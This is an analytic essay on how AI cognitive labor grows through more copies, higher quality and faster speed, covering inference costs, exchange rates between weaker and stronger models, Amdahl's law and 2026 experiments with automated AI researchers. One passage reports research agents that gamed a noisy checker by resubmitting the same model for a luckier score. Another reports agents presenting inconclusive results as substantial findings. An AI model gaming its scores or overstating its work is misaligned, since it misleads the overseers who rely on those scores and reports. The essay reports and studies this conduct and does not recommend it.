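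The tenfold figure assumes a user who always switches to the model that offers the best value. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model in their sample, the hardware-adjusted gain on GPQA Diamond disappeared, and the central estimate was a slight rise in cost. The growth rate also depends on which quality level the analyst holds fixed. Prices fell 31-fold a year for models in the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores and only 1.7-fold for those in the lowest. With the same hardware adjustment and growth in capacity, the number of copies would grow about 70-fold a year in the highest range and about 4-fold in the lowest. The 70-fold figure probably reflects some cuts in profit margins, but the difference is still too large for a single growth rate to describe the number of copies at every quality level.

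These figures also cover the whole world, and Epoch AI judges that most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI. One developer's compute can grow faster than the world's if it acquires a larger share of the chips. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled during 2025, and with a 3.2-fold gain in efficiency it could have run about 13 times as many copies of a system of a given quality at the end of the year as at the beginning.

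### Does AI labor grow 500 times faster than human labor?

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate a much higher rate. They divide AI progress into five factors, each with its own annual growth rate.

| Factor | Growth per year |
| --- | --- |
| Training compute of the largest models | 4.5-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency in training | 3-fold |
| Improvements after the main training run, such as better use of tools | 3-fold |
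| Inference efficiency | 10-fold |
| Inference compute | 2.5-fold |

The last two factors multiply to 25, so the number of AI systems at a given level of ability could grow 25-fold a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that improvements made after training could raise this to 75-fold, and that developers could do better still by running fewer but smarter models.

The 2.5-fold estimate for growth in inference compute is cautious compared with Epoch AI's figures. The tenfold estimate for inference efficiency is more doubtful. It rests mainly on one price comparison. OpenAI charged $20 per million tokens for GPT-3.5 in late 2022, and less than three years later a better model cost about $0.04. Part of this 500-fold drop came from cheaper chips, which the estimate for inference compute also includes, and part may have come from OpenAI accepting a lower profit margin after the product's first months.

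MacAskill and Moorhouse offer a theoretical argument as well. Better algorithms and more training compute together raise "effective" training compute more than tenfold a year, and they suggest that each doubling of it roughly halves the cost of running a model of given ability. One of their footnotes points to a smaller effect. It relies on the same relationship as Davidson's forecast for GPT-5 and GPT-6, in which a model ten times as large costs ten times as much to run but takes a hundred times as much compute to train. On this reasoning, a tenfold gain in effective training compute makes models only about 3.2 times cheaper to run, which matches the estimate from Gundlach and colleagues. The 25-fold growth then becomes 8-fold. (The same footnote cites an experiment with a simple board game that supports the larger effect.)

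*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* concludes from the 25-fold figure that total AI cognitive labor is growing more than 500 times faster than human cognitive labor. The number of human researchers grows by at most 4% a year, and a 25-fold rise is growth of 2,400%, which is 600 times 4%. But this ratio depends on the unit of time. Per month, AI labor grows by 31% and human labor by 0.33%, a ratio of 94. The ratio of doubling times is the same in any unit. AI labor doubles every 2.6 months at the 25-fold rate and human research labor every 17.7 years, so AI labor doubles 82 times as fast. At the 8-fold rate, AI labor doubles every four months, 53 times as fast as human research labor.

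A ratio of 53 would still be large enough for most of MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument. It does affect their claim that total research labor would grow far faster than before even if AI progress slowed by a factor of 100. If slowing means that annual growth falls from 2,400% to 24%, AI labor still grows six times as fast as human research labor. If it means that each doubling takes 100 times as long, AI labor doubles every 21 years, more slowly than human research labor. A tenfold slowdown is a safer test. Even if each doubling took ten times as long, AI labor would grow by 38% a year, which would still transform research once AI did about as much of it as people.

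To get the 25-fold figure, MacAskill and Moorhouse also assume that companies devote a roughly constant share of inference to research, and that they use additional inference compute to run more copies rather than to give each copy more compute. Both assumptions simplify the calculation, but recent evidence contradicts them.

### Cheaper old models and costlier new ones

Companies have used a good deal of their additional compute to get better answers from each copy. In the data that Gundlach and colleagues collected, the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year, while the cost of reaching any fixed score fell 5-fold to 10-fold. Both trends can hold because the best model changes each year. Suppose the price of inference falls tenfold, but the next small improvement in the score takes a hundred times as much inference. Reaching the old score then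 costs a tenth as much as before, and setting the new record costs ten times what the old record did. The trend for record-setting models is less certain because it comes from only five to seven models per benchmark.

Hardware costs fall by 30% a year, so if the cost of a benchmark run with the newest best model rises threefold in a year, the compute it uses rises 4.3-fold, assuming profit margins stay the same. The world's computing capacity grows only 3.3-fold a year, so the number of these runs that all the world's chips could complete would fall by about a quarter each year. If the cost rose 18-fold, the number would fall by 87%. In the same year, the chips could run about ten times as many copies at the previous level of quality.

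Epoch AI's list of ECI scores includes an example of how quickly a record can be matched with little compute. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro set a record of 144.6 in March 2025. In April 2026, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B scored 145.0 and, judging by its name, uses only 3 billion parameters for each token. Generating a token therefore takes about 6 billion FLOP, compared with the 100 to 600 billion that Epoch AI estimated for GPT-5, though the smaller model may need more tokens to finish the same work. By then the record was 158.6, so anyone who ran many copies of the Alibaba model had a workforce that used little compute per token but was about a year behind the best system.

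Quality and quantity compete for compute more on some tasks than on others. On GPQA Diamond, Gundlach and colleagues attribute about half of the measured progress to higher spending on each run, and models below a fixed cost have almost stopped improving. Cost mattered much less for mathematics and software. A model that cost $0.10 to run on the mathematics benchmark scored about as well as a $1 model from three months earlier. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that these two fields benefited more from reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts during training. Reinforcement learning can improve a model without making each answer more expensive, in which case the developer gains quality without having to run fewer copies.

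### Compute spent and work done at OpenAI

A laboratory can also increase the AI labor available for research by moving compute from other uses. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the median member of its research organization, ranked by coding-agent use, was using more than $600 of inference a day at OpenAI's prices for outside developers. *Is the 3x AI Productivity Gain just a Computer that Never Sleeps?* (2026), by the investor Tunguz, puts the figure at $14 in late March. The median therefore rose about 40-fold in under five months, whereas OpenAI's total compute quadrupled over all of 2025. Purchases of new chips can't plausibly account for the increase, so the share of compute going to researchers' agents almost certainly rose.

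Research labor inside the company was therefore growing faster than a constant share of compute would allow, at least for a time. The median exaggerates the growth of total spending, though, if the heaviest users had adopted agents earlier. Reallocation also can't continue indefinitely. If research agents use 1% of a company's compute, giving them all of it increases their compute 100-fold. After that, their labor can grow only as fast as total compute and efficiency do.

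It is harder to tell how much more work this spending produced. Tunguz writes that a 40-fold rise in spending bought three times the work-hours, but the two numbers are not comparable. The second comes from OpenAI's report that in mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor. That ratio compares agents' time with people's time in a single month, so it doesn't show how much agents' time had grown since March. OpenAI says the ratio was below 1 before June. If it was 0.3 in March, agents' running time had grown about tenfold by August, and if it was 0.1, 31-fold.

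Dividing $600 by 3.1 does not give the price of an agent's workday, because the running time covers the whole research organization, while the $600 is only the median user's spending. The top tenth of users each spent more than $7,000 a day, which alone brings the average above $700.

Running time is also an imperfect measure of work. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the agents' output. But agents succeeded more often as the year went on, so an hour of running time probably produced more in July than in January. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that researchers also had much more compute for experiments than in 2025. OpenAI expects overall research progress to grow more slowly than these figures, because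 the tasks hardest to automate take up a growing share of researchers' effort.

Reallocation can also reduce the use of the best system while total compute hardly changes. On August 7, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model after preliminary evidence that it might have dangerous hacking abilities. Over the next week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning with Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, and the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%. The increase offset about 85% of the loss, which implies that the total fell by about 2%. These chips were training models, so the figures don't measure AI labor directly, but they show how quickly a company can switch its hardware from its best model to weaker ones.

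### An invented five-year series

A change can reach one quantity years before the other, so two people can agree on everything that happened and still disagree about when a takeoff began. The following series gives an invented score for the best system and total AI cognitive labor, W, in human-equivalents. In an ordinary year, the score rises by 10 points, while new chips and greater efficiency raise W tenfold.

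| Year | Best score | Change in score | W | Growth in W |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | | 10 | |
| 1 | 110 | +10 | 100 | 10-fold |
| 2 | 150 | +40 | 1,000 | 10-fold |
| 3 | 160 | +10 | 10,000 | 10-fold |
| 4 | 170 | +10 | 3 million | 300-fold |
| 5 | 180 | +10 | 30 million | 10-fold |

In year 2, a new training method produces a much better model, but running it is so expensive that the developer gives it only 1% of the chips. Older models still do nearly all of the labor. In year 4, engineers make the year-2 model as cheap to run as the old ones. Each of its copies does the work of 30 old copies, so W grows 30 times as much as in an ordinary year. The best score rises by its usual 10 points, because the developer's newest model was already better than the year-2 model.

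The best score jumps in year 2 and rises gradually in every other year, while W's growth is unremarkable in year 2 and explosive in year 4. Five-year averages, about 16 points a year for the score and 20-fold a year for W, would hide both events. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly warn that most of the growth in a factor over their ten-year projections could occur within a short period.

The choice of axis can add a further apparent difference. On an ordinary graph, W would look flat until year 3 and then rise steeply. Even if it had grown tenfold every year, 90% of the total increase would fall in the last year. On a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold increase takes up the same distance, steady growth is a straight line and only year 4 stands out. Epoch AI takes the logarithm of METR's time horizon to put progress on a roughly linear scale. The ECI rises in a roughly straight line without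 this step. Plotting W on an ordinary axis beside the ECI would therefore make the growth of AI labor look explosive and the improvement of the best system look gradual, even if neither had changed pace.

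## How many weaker systems are worth one stronger system?

The formula for total AI cognitive labor, W = N × s × q, lets extra copies make up for any shortfall in quality. If a weak copy does a hundredth of the work of a strong one, a hundred weak copies are worth one strong copy. The standard economic model of research, which Charles Jones published in 1995, has the same property because it adds all research effort together. Tadepalli objects that in such a model, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

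At the other extreme, no number of weaker workers ever equals a stronger one. As a general rule this is wrong too, since a hundred students could label data or repeat a routine experiment faster than Radford could alone. Suppose a research project consists of 100 tasks, and a student can do 90 of them at a tenth of Radford's pace. Ten students then match Radford on those 90 tasks, but a million students would leave the other ten unfinished. The project as a whole has no single exchange rate between students and Radford. (Tadepalli's own model divides research in this way, into tasks that AI can and cannot do.)

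### Brains, crowds and societies of agents

Bostrom's main evidence for the importance of quality is the human lead over other animals, which neither speed nor numbers seems to explain. Members of small, isolated hunter-gatherer bands have skills that no other animal has, which Bostrom offers as a reply to the objection that humans owe their achievements to a vast collective of humans and not to better brains. He concedes that the example is hard to interpret, because even an isolated band learns through language from many earlier generations.

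In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a related argument, inferring from human evolution that the returns to building better minds don't fall off steeply. A human brain has about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's, and Yudkowsky suspects that better mental algorithms account for much of the difference in ability. He also argues that human ancestors kept getting smarter under fairly steady evolutionary pressure, without needing ever longer periods or vastly larger brains for each improvement.

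He thinks larger groups are a poor substitute, partly because people can exchange thoughts only through slow channels such as speech. His example is a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on their moves with the help of expert advisers. The group played better than its members could have alone, but Kasparov won. AI copies might do better than the chess players because they can exchange text much faster.

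However, copies of a model lack one advantage of a large human population. Bostrom's imaginary MegaEarth is productive because people differ, so a larger population includes more exceptional people. A million copies of one model all have the same abilities, so adding copies doesn't produce a more exceptional one.

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, argue that each earlier leap in intelligence came from a new kind of social unit, not from an upgrade to individual brains. Primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups, and language let knowledge accumulate over generations. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't understand their economic function, but the accounting system achieved more than he could have. Evans and colleagues expect the next leap to come from billions of people working with hundreds of billions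 of AI agents, in institutions that divide roles as a court does among judge, attorney and jury.

They also cite their own research on two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. On hard problems, these models write out something like a debate, questioning and correcting themselves from different points of view. When the researchers strengthened this pattern, the models became more accurate. But the debate takes place within the text of a single copy, so the experiment is evidence about what makes one copy better, not about whether many copies of a weak model can match a strong one.

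The historical argument is more relevant, though quality matters there too. Chimpanzees also live in groups, but without language they have not built up anything like human science. Having more individuals began to help on a large scale only once they could pass on complicated ideas. If AI systems are similar, extra copies can replace a stronger system only when each copy is already good enough to contribute to the work.

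### A price for capability in copies

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use a formula that lies between the two extremes.

Effective researchers = K × C^γ

Here K is the inference compute available for research, which limits how many copies can run, and C is the model's capability. The higher the quality-quantity exponent, γ, the more copies of a worse model it takes to match a better one. If γ were 0, the better model would be worth no more than the worse one.

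Cunningham and colleagues define C as e^ECI, where e is about 2.718 and ECI is the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A model that leads another by d points is then worth e^(γd) copies of the weaker model. Only the difference between the scores matters, so the result doesn't depend on where Epoch AI placed the zero of its scale. Available estimates of γ range from about 0.15 to 0.3.

| Lead in ECI points | Copies needed if γ = 0.15 | Copies needed if γ = 0.3 |
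| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.16 | 1.35 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 4.5 |
| 15 | 9.5 | 90 |
| 20 | 20 | 400 |
| 30 | 90 | 8,100 |

GPT-5 leads Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 20 points, so one copy of GPT-5 is worth between 20 and 400 copies of the older model. Doubling the exponent γ squares the number of copies, so when the lead is large, even modest uncertainty about γ makes the number of copies very uncertain.

The range is also too wide to settle whether quality or quantity is growing faster. The best system gains about 14 points a year, which is worth an 8-fold increase in copies at the low end of the range and a 67-fold increase at the high end. The number of copies that the world's chips can run at a fixed level of quality grows about tenfold a year, so quality is growing faster only if γ is above 0.16.

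A developer choosing between two models also has to consider how much compute each copy uses. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B scores 5 points below GPT-5, so it takes 2.1 to 4.5 copies of Qwen to match one copy of GPT-5. But Qwen probably needs between a seventeenth and a hundredth of the compute that GPT-5 needs per token. If both models used the same number of tokens for a job, the same chips would therefore do roughly 4 to 47 times as much work running Qwen. An advantage that large would make it hard to explain why companies pay so much to run larger models. Perhaps Qwen's benchmark scores overstate its usefulness, or perhaps much of the work that customers pay for includes steps it can't do.

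### Where the exponent comes from

The estimate of γ relies on *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023), which examines several techniques for improving a model's results by using more compute when it runs. It concludes that, for most language tasks, a developer could train a model with a tenth of the compute and compensate by using 10 to 100 times as much compute on each answer.

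Expressing this in ECI points requires knowing how much training compute a point is worth. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from Epoch AI's data that the ECI rises by 6.5 points for each log point of training compute, or 15 points for each tenfold increase. A 15-point lead is then worth 10 to 100 times as much inference compute. Dividing the natural logarithms of 10 and 100 by 15 gives values for γ of 0.15 and 0.31. The 15-point row of the table therefore repeats the original estimate, apart from rounding.

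Cunningham and colleagues warn that the two studies they combine cover different tasks and generations of models. Villalobos and Atkinson's data came from programming contests, mathematics, image recognition and the board game Hex, and their language models predate today's reasoning models. The formula also treats extra compute spent on one answer as equivalent to extra researchers, but ten times as much thinking about one question isn't obviously equivalent to ten researchers, who could work on ten questions.

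A more recent check gives a similar value. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, compared groups of models whose training compute differed by about a factor of ten. The models with less training needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, and those with more training needed 111,300. The paper describes this difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25-fold, but its token counts give a ratio of 14. With 15 ECI points per tenfold increase in training, a ratio of 14 implies a γ of about 0.18, and a ratio of 25 implies 0.21. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* reports that ten times as much inference often helps as much as 3 to 10 times as much training, which is the same range. This is weaker support because Villalobos and Atkinson are one of its two sources.

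A single value of γ hides large differences between tasks. Ruiloba Portilla also compared two OpenAI models that were released on the same day, though the larger took nine times as much compute to train. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, each extra token raised the larger model's score about five times as much as the smaller model's. On tau2-bench, which simulates customer service, the smaller model gained more per token. Letting both models think longer therefore widens the gap between them on SciCode and narrows it on tau2-bench.

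The formula's most doubtful assumption is that the exchange has no limit. Villalobos and Atkinson found limits that depend on the kind of task. The last column of the table converts their estimates of the training compute saved into ECI points, at 15 points for each tenfold saving.

| Kind of task | Extra inference | Training compute saved | Equivalent lead in ECI points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
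| Most language tasks | 10 to 100 times | 10-fold | 15 |
| Tasks with sequential reasoning or easier parts | 100 to 1,000 times | 100-fold | 30 |
| Tasks with cheap checking and many attempts | 100,000 to 1 million times | 1,000- to 10,000-fold | 45 to 60 |

For all three kinds of task, offsetting a tenfold cut in training compute takes 10 to 100 times as much inference. The tasks differ mainly in how much training compute inference can replace. Since the best system gains about 14 points a year, extra inference could make up for roughly one year of progress on ordinary language tasks. It could make up for three or four years where answers are easy to check, although Villalobos and Atkinson have little confidence in this figure because they extrapolated well beyond their data.

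Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns* likewise treats the two kinds of compute as interchangeable only within a limited range, beyond which returns diminish. With a constant γ there is no such limit, so enough copies can match any lead. Tadepalli's objection therefore applies to this formula as well, because it implies that a large enough number of students could match Radford.

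### Repeated attempts

The simplest way to turn extra copies into better results is to have them all attempt the same problem and keep an answer that works. Copies of a model can produce different answers because its output is partly random. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 10,000 attempts | Attempts for an even chance |
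| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 7 |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% | 69 |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 63% | 6,931 |
| One in a million | 0.001% | 0.01% | 1% | 693,147 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No number |

If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a hundred copies will solve it more often than not. For a model with a one-in-a-million success rate, even 10,000 copies have only a 1% chance. Someone who tried each model once might think both were equally hopeless, but the first needs only a few dozen more attempts to probably succeed, while the second needs hundreds of thousands.

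These figures assume that someone can recognize a correct answer. A programmer can run tests on code, for example, and a computer can check a formal proof. Without a check, the user has to pick an answer at random, and the chance that it is correct is still p, however many copies took part. Taking a vote can help if the correct answer is the most common one, but if most copies make the same mistake, voting makes the user more likely to end up with that mistake.

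An imperfect checker limits the gain from making more attempts. Suppose the success rate is 1% and an automatic checker accepts every correct answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, it would accept 100 correct answers and 495 wrong ones, so an accepted answer would have only a 17% chance of being correct. The chance would still be 17% with a million attempts, because the numbers of correct and wrong answers would grow in the same proportion. If a person can carefully examine ten of the accepted answers, the chance of finding at least one correct answer is 84%.

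If the success rate is 0.01% instead, the same checker passes one correct answer and 500 wrong ones. The person who examines ten of these answers has a 2% chance of finding the correct one. For nine in ten accepted answers to be correct, the checker could pass only about one in 90,000 wrong answers. Weaker models therefore need better checkers as well as more attempts.

Villalobos and Atkinson found this pattern in results from AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming contests. When AlphaCode could submit only ten of its answers, about 28 times as much inference made up for a tenfold reduction in training compute, and more attempts beyond that didn't help. When it could test every answer, its success rate was still rising at the largest number of attempts in the data. With Minerva, a Google model for mathematics, the success rate leveled off even when one correct answer among all the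 attempts was enough. One explanation is that attempts aren't independent. If a model has a 20% chance of solving each problem in one half of a test and no chance of solving the rest, repeated attempts can raise its score to 50% at most.

### Longer thinking and division of labor

A developer can also let each copy work longer on a problem. A reasoning model can notice a mistake and try another approach, which a model that answers immediately cannot do. According to Ruiloba Portilla, on some science and mathematics benchmarks, reasoning models matched non-reasoning models trained with ten times as much compute. But in every half-year period he examined, scores stopped rising beyond some number of tokens, and the models that used the most tokens usually didn't have the highest scores.

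On most of the benchmarks, newer models could use more tokens than older ones before their scores leveled off. This is a problem for the formula K × C^γ, in which doubling the compute doubles the effective workforce whatever the model's capability. If better models can use more thinking, quality also raises the value of additional inference. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* limits its case for more inference to tasks that a model can solve at all.

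Division of labor works differently, because each copy gets only part of the problem. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model completes each step correctly 95% of the time. If one mistake ruins the result, the model finishes the whole task correctly only 36% of the time. If it can check each step and try it up to three times, it succeeds 99.7% of the time. But if it has only a 0.1% chance of getting one step right, three tries give it about a 0.3% chance of finishing the task, even if it always gets the other 19 right. Splitting up a task helps a weak model only if none of the parts is too hard for it, and someone has to find such a split first.

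Coordination problems cause further losses. Chan and colleagues note that additional researchers may duplicate each other's work, and that the most valuable research may be hard to do in parallel. Copies of a single model seem especially likely to duplicate work, since they tend to have the same ideas.

### AI researchers with and without a scoreboard

In two 2026 experiments, agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on research projects, with very different results. In one, the agents could measure their success automatically. In the other, they had to answer open-ended questions, and human experts judged their answers.

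In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to correct ten kinds of bad behavior, such as deception and flattering agreement with the user, in small language models. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, applied it for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a score based on three to five benchmarks. It then shared the result with the other agents and started again. The evaluation disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

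The agents reduced all ten failures but did not eliminate them. For each failure, the best-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Twenty-eight experienced researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Running five agents for that long cost about $130 in inference, not counting the chips for training, while a human researcher cost up to $1,200 for eight hours.

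This comparison reflects the benefit of repeated attempts more than the quality of individual ideas. The human researchers could not test and revise their proposals, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Picking the highest of many noisy scores also exaggerates how good the winner is. If 150 equally good methods had scores with a random error of 2 points, the best score would be about 5 points too high. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. The tests on unseen benchmarks are better evidence that the methods worked.

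Some of the agents discovered on their own that they could exploit a noisy checker by resubmitting the same model, which might get a better score by chance. Chen and colleagues identified 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating, and 26 of those were resubmissions of this kind. One of the 26 reached the top three for its problem.

In the same experiment, 98% of the methods proposed for flattering agreement used the same basic approach, so 150 attempts explored far fewer than 150 different ideas. When Chen and colleagues stopped the agents from reading each other's results, the agents achieved 17.1% of the possible improvement, down from 23.3%. This was a single run, but it suggests that a workforce of the same size and quality can do noticeably less when its members don't share what they learn.

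In a further test, Chen and colleagues used a weaker model to improve a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5, with an ECI score of 156, created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 158. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version reached 65% on an automated audit of its behavior. The released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, reached 72%. An AI researcher doesn't have to be better than the system it is working on if the results can be scored reliably enough.

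Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave their agents research questions with no such score to improve. The questions came from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of inference and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

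Kirgis and colleagues chose the authors as judges because ordinary conference reviewing is noisy. When two NeurIPS committees judged the same submissions, they disagreed on about a quarter of them, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated. A developer who submits enough mediocre AI-written papers can therefore expect some to be accepted.

The agents completed all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented inconclusive negative results as substantial findings. They gave up their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the new attempt failed in nearly all the same ways.

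More compute would probably not have fixed these papers, because both agents finished with more than half of their inference budget unused. The agents also sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times. The reviewers never recommended acceptance and identified many of the flaws that the human authors later found, but the agents usually responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the research. Rejecting bad drafts is not enough when a system has almost no chance of producing a good one.

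Two papers are a small sample. The judges also knew that an AI had written them, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The experiment doesn't rule out that a very large number of attempts would succeed. If one run in 100 produced an acceptable paper, 69 runs would give an even chance of getting one. At less than $1,500 per run, the inference would cost under $104,000, which an AI company could easily afford. Reviewing would be harder to arrange. If an expert needed two days per paper, 69 papers would take 138 working days, perhaps as long as doing the research without AI. AI reviewers might filter out most of the failures, but the experiment gave them no good papers to review, so nobody knows whether they would have recognized one.

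In some research, even experts may not be able to tell good work from bad. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis and colleagues, argues that AI safety research includes many such tasks. Agents could produce convincing results with systematic errors that neither they nor their human supervisors notice, and a company might then wrongly conclude that its next system was safe. Additional copies of the same model would probably repeat the same errors, and their agreement could make the conclusion look better supported than it was.

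## Is a faster system worth more than extra copies?

In the formula W = N × s × q, speed and copies are interchangeable. A million copies at human speed and 20,000 equally good copies at 50 times human speed both give a W of one million. But the faster workforce would finish the same project sooner, because some steps have to wait for the results of earlier ones, and adding copies doesn't shorten that sequence. A larger group also loses time when its members repeat each other's work or have to coordinate.

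A language model writes text serially, choosing each token based on the tokens before it, so a second copy can't write the end of an argument while the first is still working out the beginning. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) argues that the serial nature of computation has large consequences for the design of models and hardware.

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer architecture, gives the most that extra copies of an AI system can speed up a project of fixed size. Suppose one copy would finish the project in one unit of time, and a fraction f of the work divides evenly among any number of copies. With N copies, that part takes f/N. The rest must be done in sequence and still takes 1 − f. The speed-up is the original time divided by the new time, or 1/((1 − f) + f/N).

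Speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/N)

If 90% of the work can be divided among copies, 50 copies need 0.1 + 0.9/50 = 0.118 of the time one copy needs, so they finish about 8.5 times as fast. Even an unlimited number of copies would finish only 10 times as fast, because extra copies don't shorten the sequential 10%.

| Copies | Speed-up | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | |
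| 10 | 5.3 | 5.3-fold |
| 100 | 9.2 | 1.7-fold |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 1.08-fold |
| No limit | 10 | |

A single copy that works 50 times as fast would finish the same project in one-fiftieth of the time if the project were all thinking, because it also gets through the sequential steps faster. Thinking faster doesn't shorten the time spent waiting for other things, such as experiments. The same formula applies, with f as the share of time spent thinking and the speed multiplier s in place of N. If 30% of a project's time goes to waiting for experiments, thinking 50 times faster speeds up the project by 1 / (0.3 + 0.7/50), or about 3.2 times, and even instantaneous thought would speed it up only about 3.3 times.

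In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Duraisamy (2025) applies Amdahl's law to science in general, where AI may not do much to shorten steps such as peer review. In his example, speeding up 40% of the work 90-fold makes the whole only about 1.65 times as fast. He calls the analysis simplistic because it holds the bottlenecks fixed.

The longest wait in AI development is probably the training run, which can take three months or more according to Chan and colleagues. Suppose a company needs a year to produce a new model and spends three months of it on the final run. If its researchers thought 50 times faster, the cycle would shrink to about 3.2 months, making it about 3.8 times faster. The company might avoid some of the wait by repeatedly improving the same model after training, but Chan and colleagues consider it unclear how much a model could be improved this way.

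Amdahl's law assumes that the goal is to finish one project sooner. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) contrasts it with Gustafson's law, which concerns using extra capacity to do more work in the same time. Fifty copies working on separate projects could finish as many per year as one copy running at 50 times the speed. But they would deliver their first result no sooner than a single copy at normal speed, which matters when each question depends on the previous answer.

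### When the slow step is a person

Liang uses the logic of Amdahl's law to estimate how much human effort remains when people direct AI agents. In his model, a task consists of E decisions. A fraction ν of them are novel, meaning that the agent can't reliably infer what the person wants, so the person has to specify it. The person also checks the output, corrects errors and divides the task into suitable pieces. If these jobs cost v, c and d units of effort per decision, the total is

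Human effort = (ν + v + c + d) × E

Suppose a person delegates a task of 1,000 decisions to AI agents, and 10% of the decisions are novel. If specifying a novel decision takes the person one unit of effort and checking any decision takes 0.05, the task takes 150 units of human effort, not counting corrections or planning. A task twice as large takes 300. If the person would need one unit per decision when working alone, agents can reduce the effort at most 6.7-fold, however many there are and however fast they run. Better agents reduce the human effort per decision, but the total still grows in proportion to the task unless the effort of specifying, checking, correcting and planning all falls to zero.

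Liang acknowledges that this proportionality is essentially built into the assumptions. His simulations reproduce it, but they use the same assumptions, so they don't test them. The model is more useful for showing what would have to change for the result to be different.

| Assumption | If it fails |
| --- | --- |
| Decisions are independent | One general instruction can settle many decisions, which greatly reduces effort |
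| Each decision is either novel or routine | The boundary is less sharp, but effort still grows in proportion to the task |
| Checking takes effort in proportion to output | Automated tests or formal proofs can make checking nearly free |
| People know what they want in advance | They have to stay involved to react to results |
| The agent doesn't learn during the task | The share of novel decisions can fall as work proceeds |

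Liang thinks the last assumption is the most likely to fail. If the chance that a decision is novel falls in inverse proportion to the number already made, a person specifies only seven or eight of the first 1,000 decisions and about 14 of the first million.

Liang's argument about errors is weaker than he suggests. By his own formula, if an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, a person has to check it every 22 steps to keep each stretch of work at least 80% reliable. If the agent is right 99.9% of the time, it needs a check every 223 steps. A tenfold reduction in errors therefore brings a tenfold reduction in checks, although Liang writes that the frequency of checks falls only logarithmically as agents improve.

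The model suits companies whose staff still direct the agents, such as Anthropic, which in August 2026 rated none of its research and development as fully autonomous. Liang leaves out AI systems that set their own goals. AI agents that made the novel decisions themselves would no longer have to wait for a person, though they could still interfere with each other's work.

### The parallelization penalty

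Economists rarely know which steps in a research field are sequential, so they summarize all the losses from parallel work in a single exponent, λ, called the parallelization penalty. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) reviews ways to estimate λ in Jones's 1995 model of research.

Growth rate of technology = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

Here A is the level of technology, I is research effort, and θ is a constant. The exponent β describes how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. If λ is 1, doubling research effort doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, having 100 times as many researchers working in parallel raises the rate only tenfold, because 100^0.5 is 10.

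Increasing speed doesn't bring the diminishing returns that adding copies does. If every researcher and every experiment runs ten times as fast, the laboratory takes the same steps in the same order in a tenth of the time. For researchers of equal quality, the rate of progress is then proportional to s × N^λ, where s is speed, N is the number of copies, and λ is less than 1 because of the diminishing returns to copies. Matching a tenfold increase in speed takes 10^(1/λ) times as many copies.

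| λ | Faster progress from 100 times the copies | Increase in copies that matches a tenfold speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 2.5-fold | 100,000-fold |
| 0.3 | 4-fold | 2,150-fold |
| 0.5 | 10-fold | 100-fold |
| 0.75 | 32-fold | 22-fold |
| 1 | 100-fold | 10-fold |

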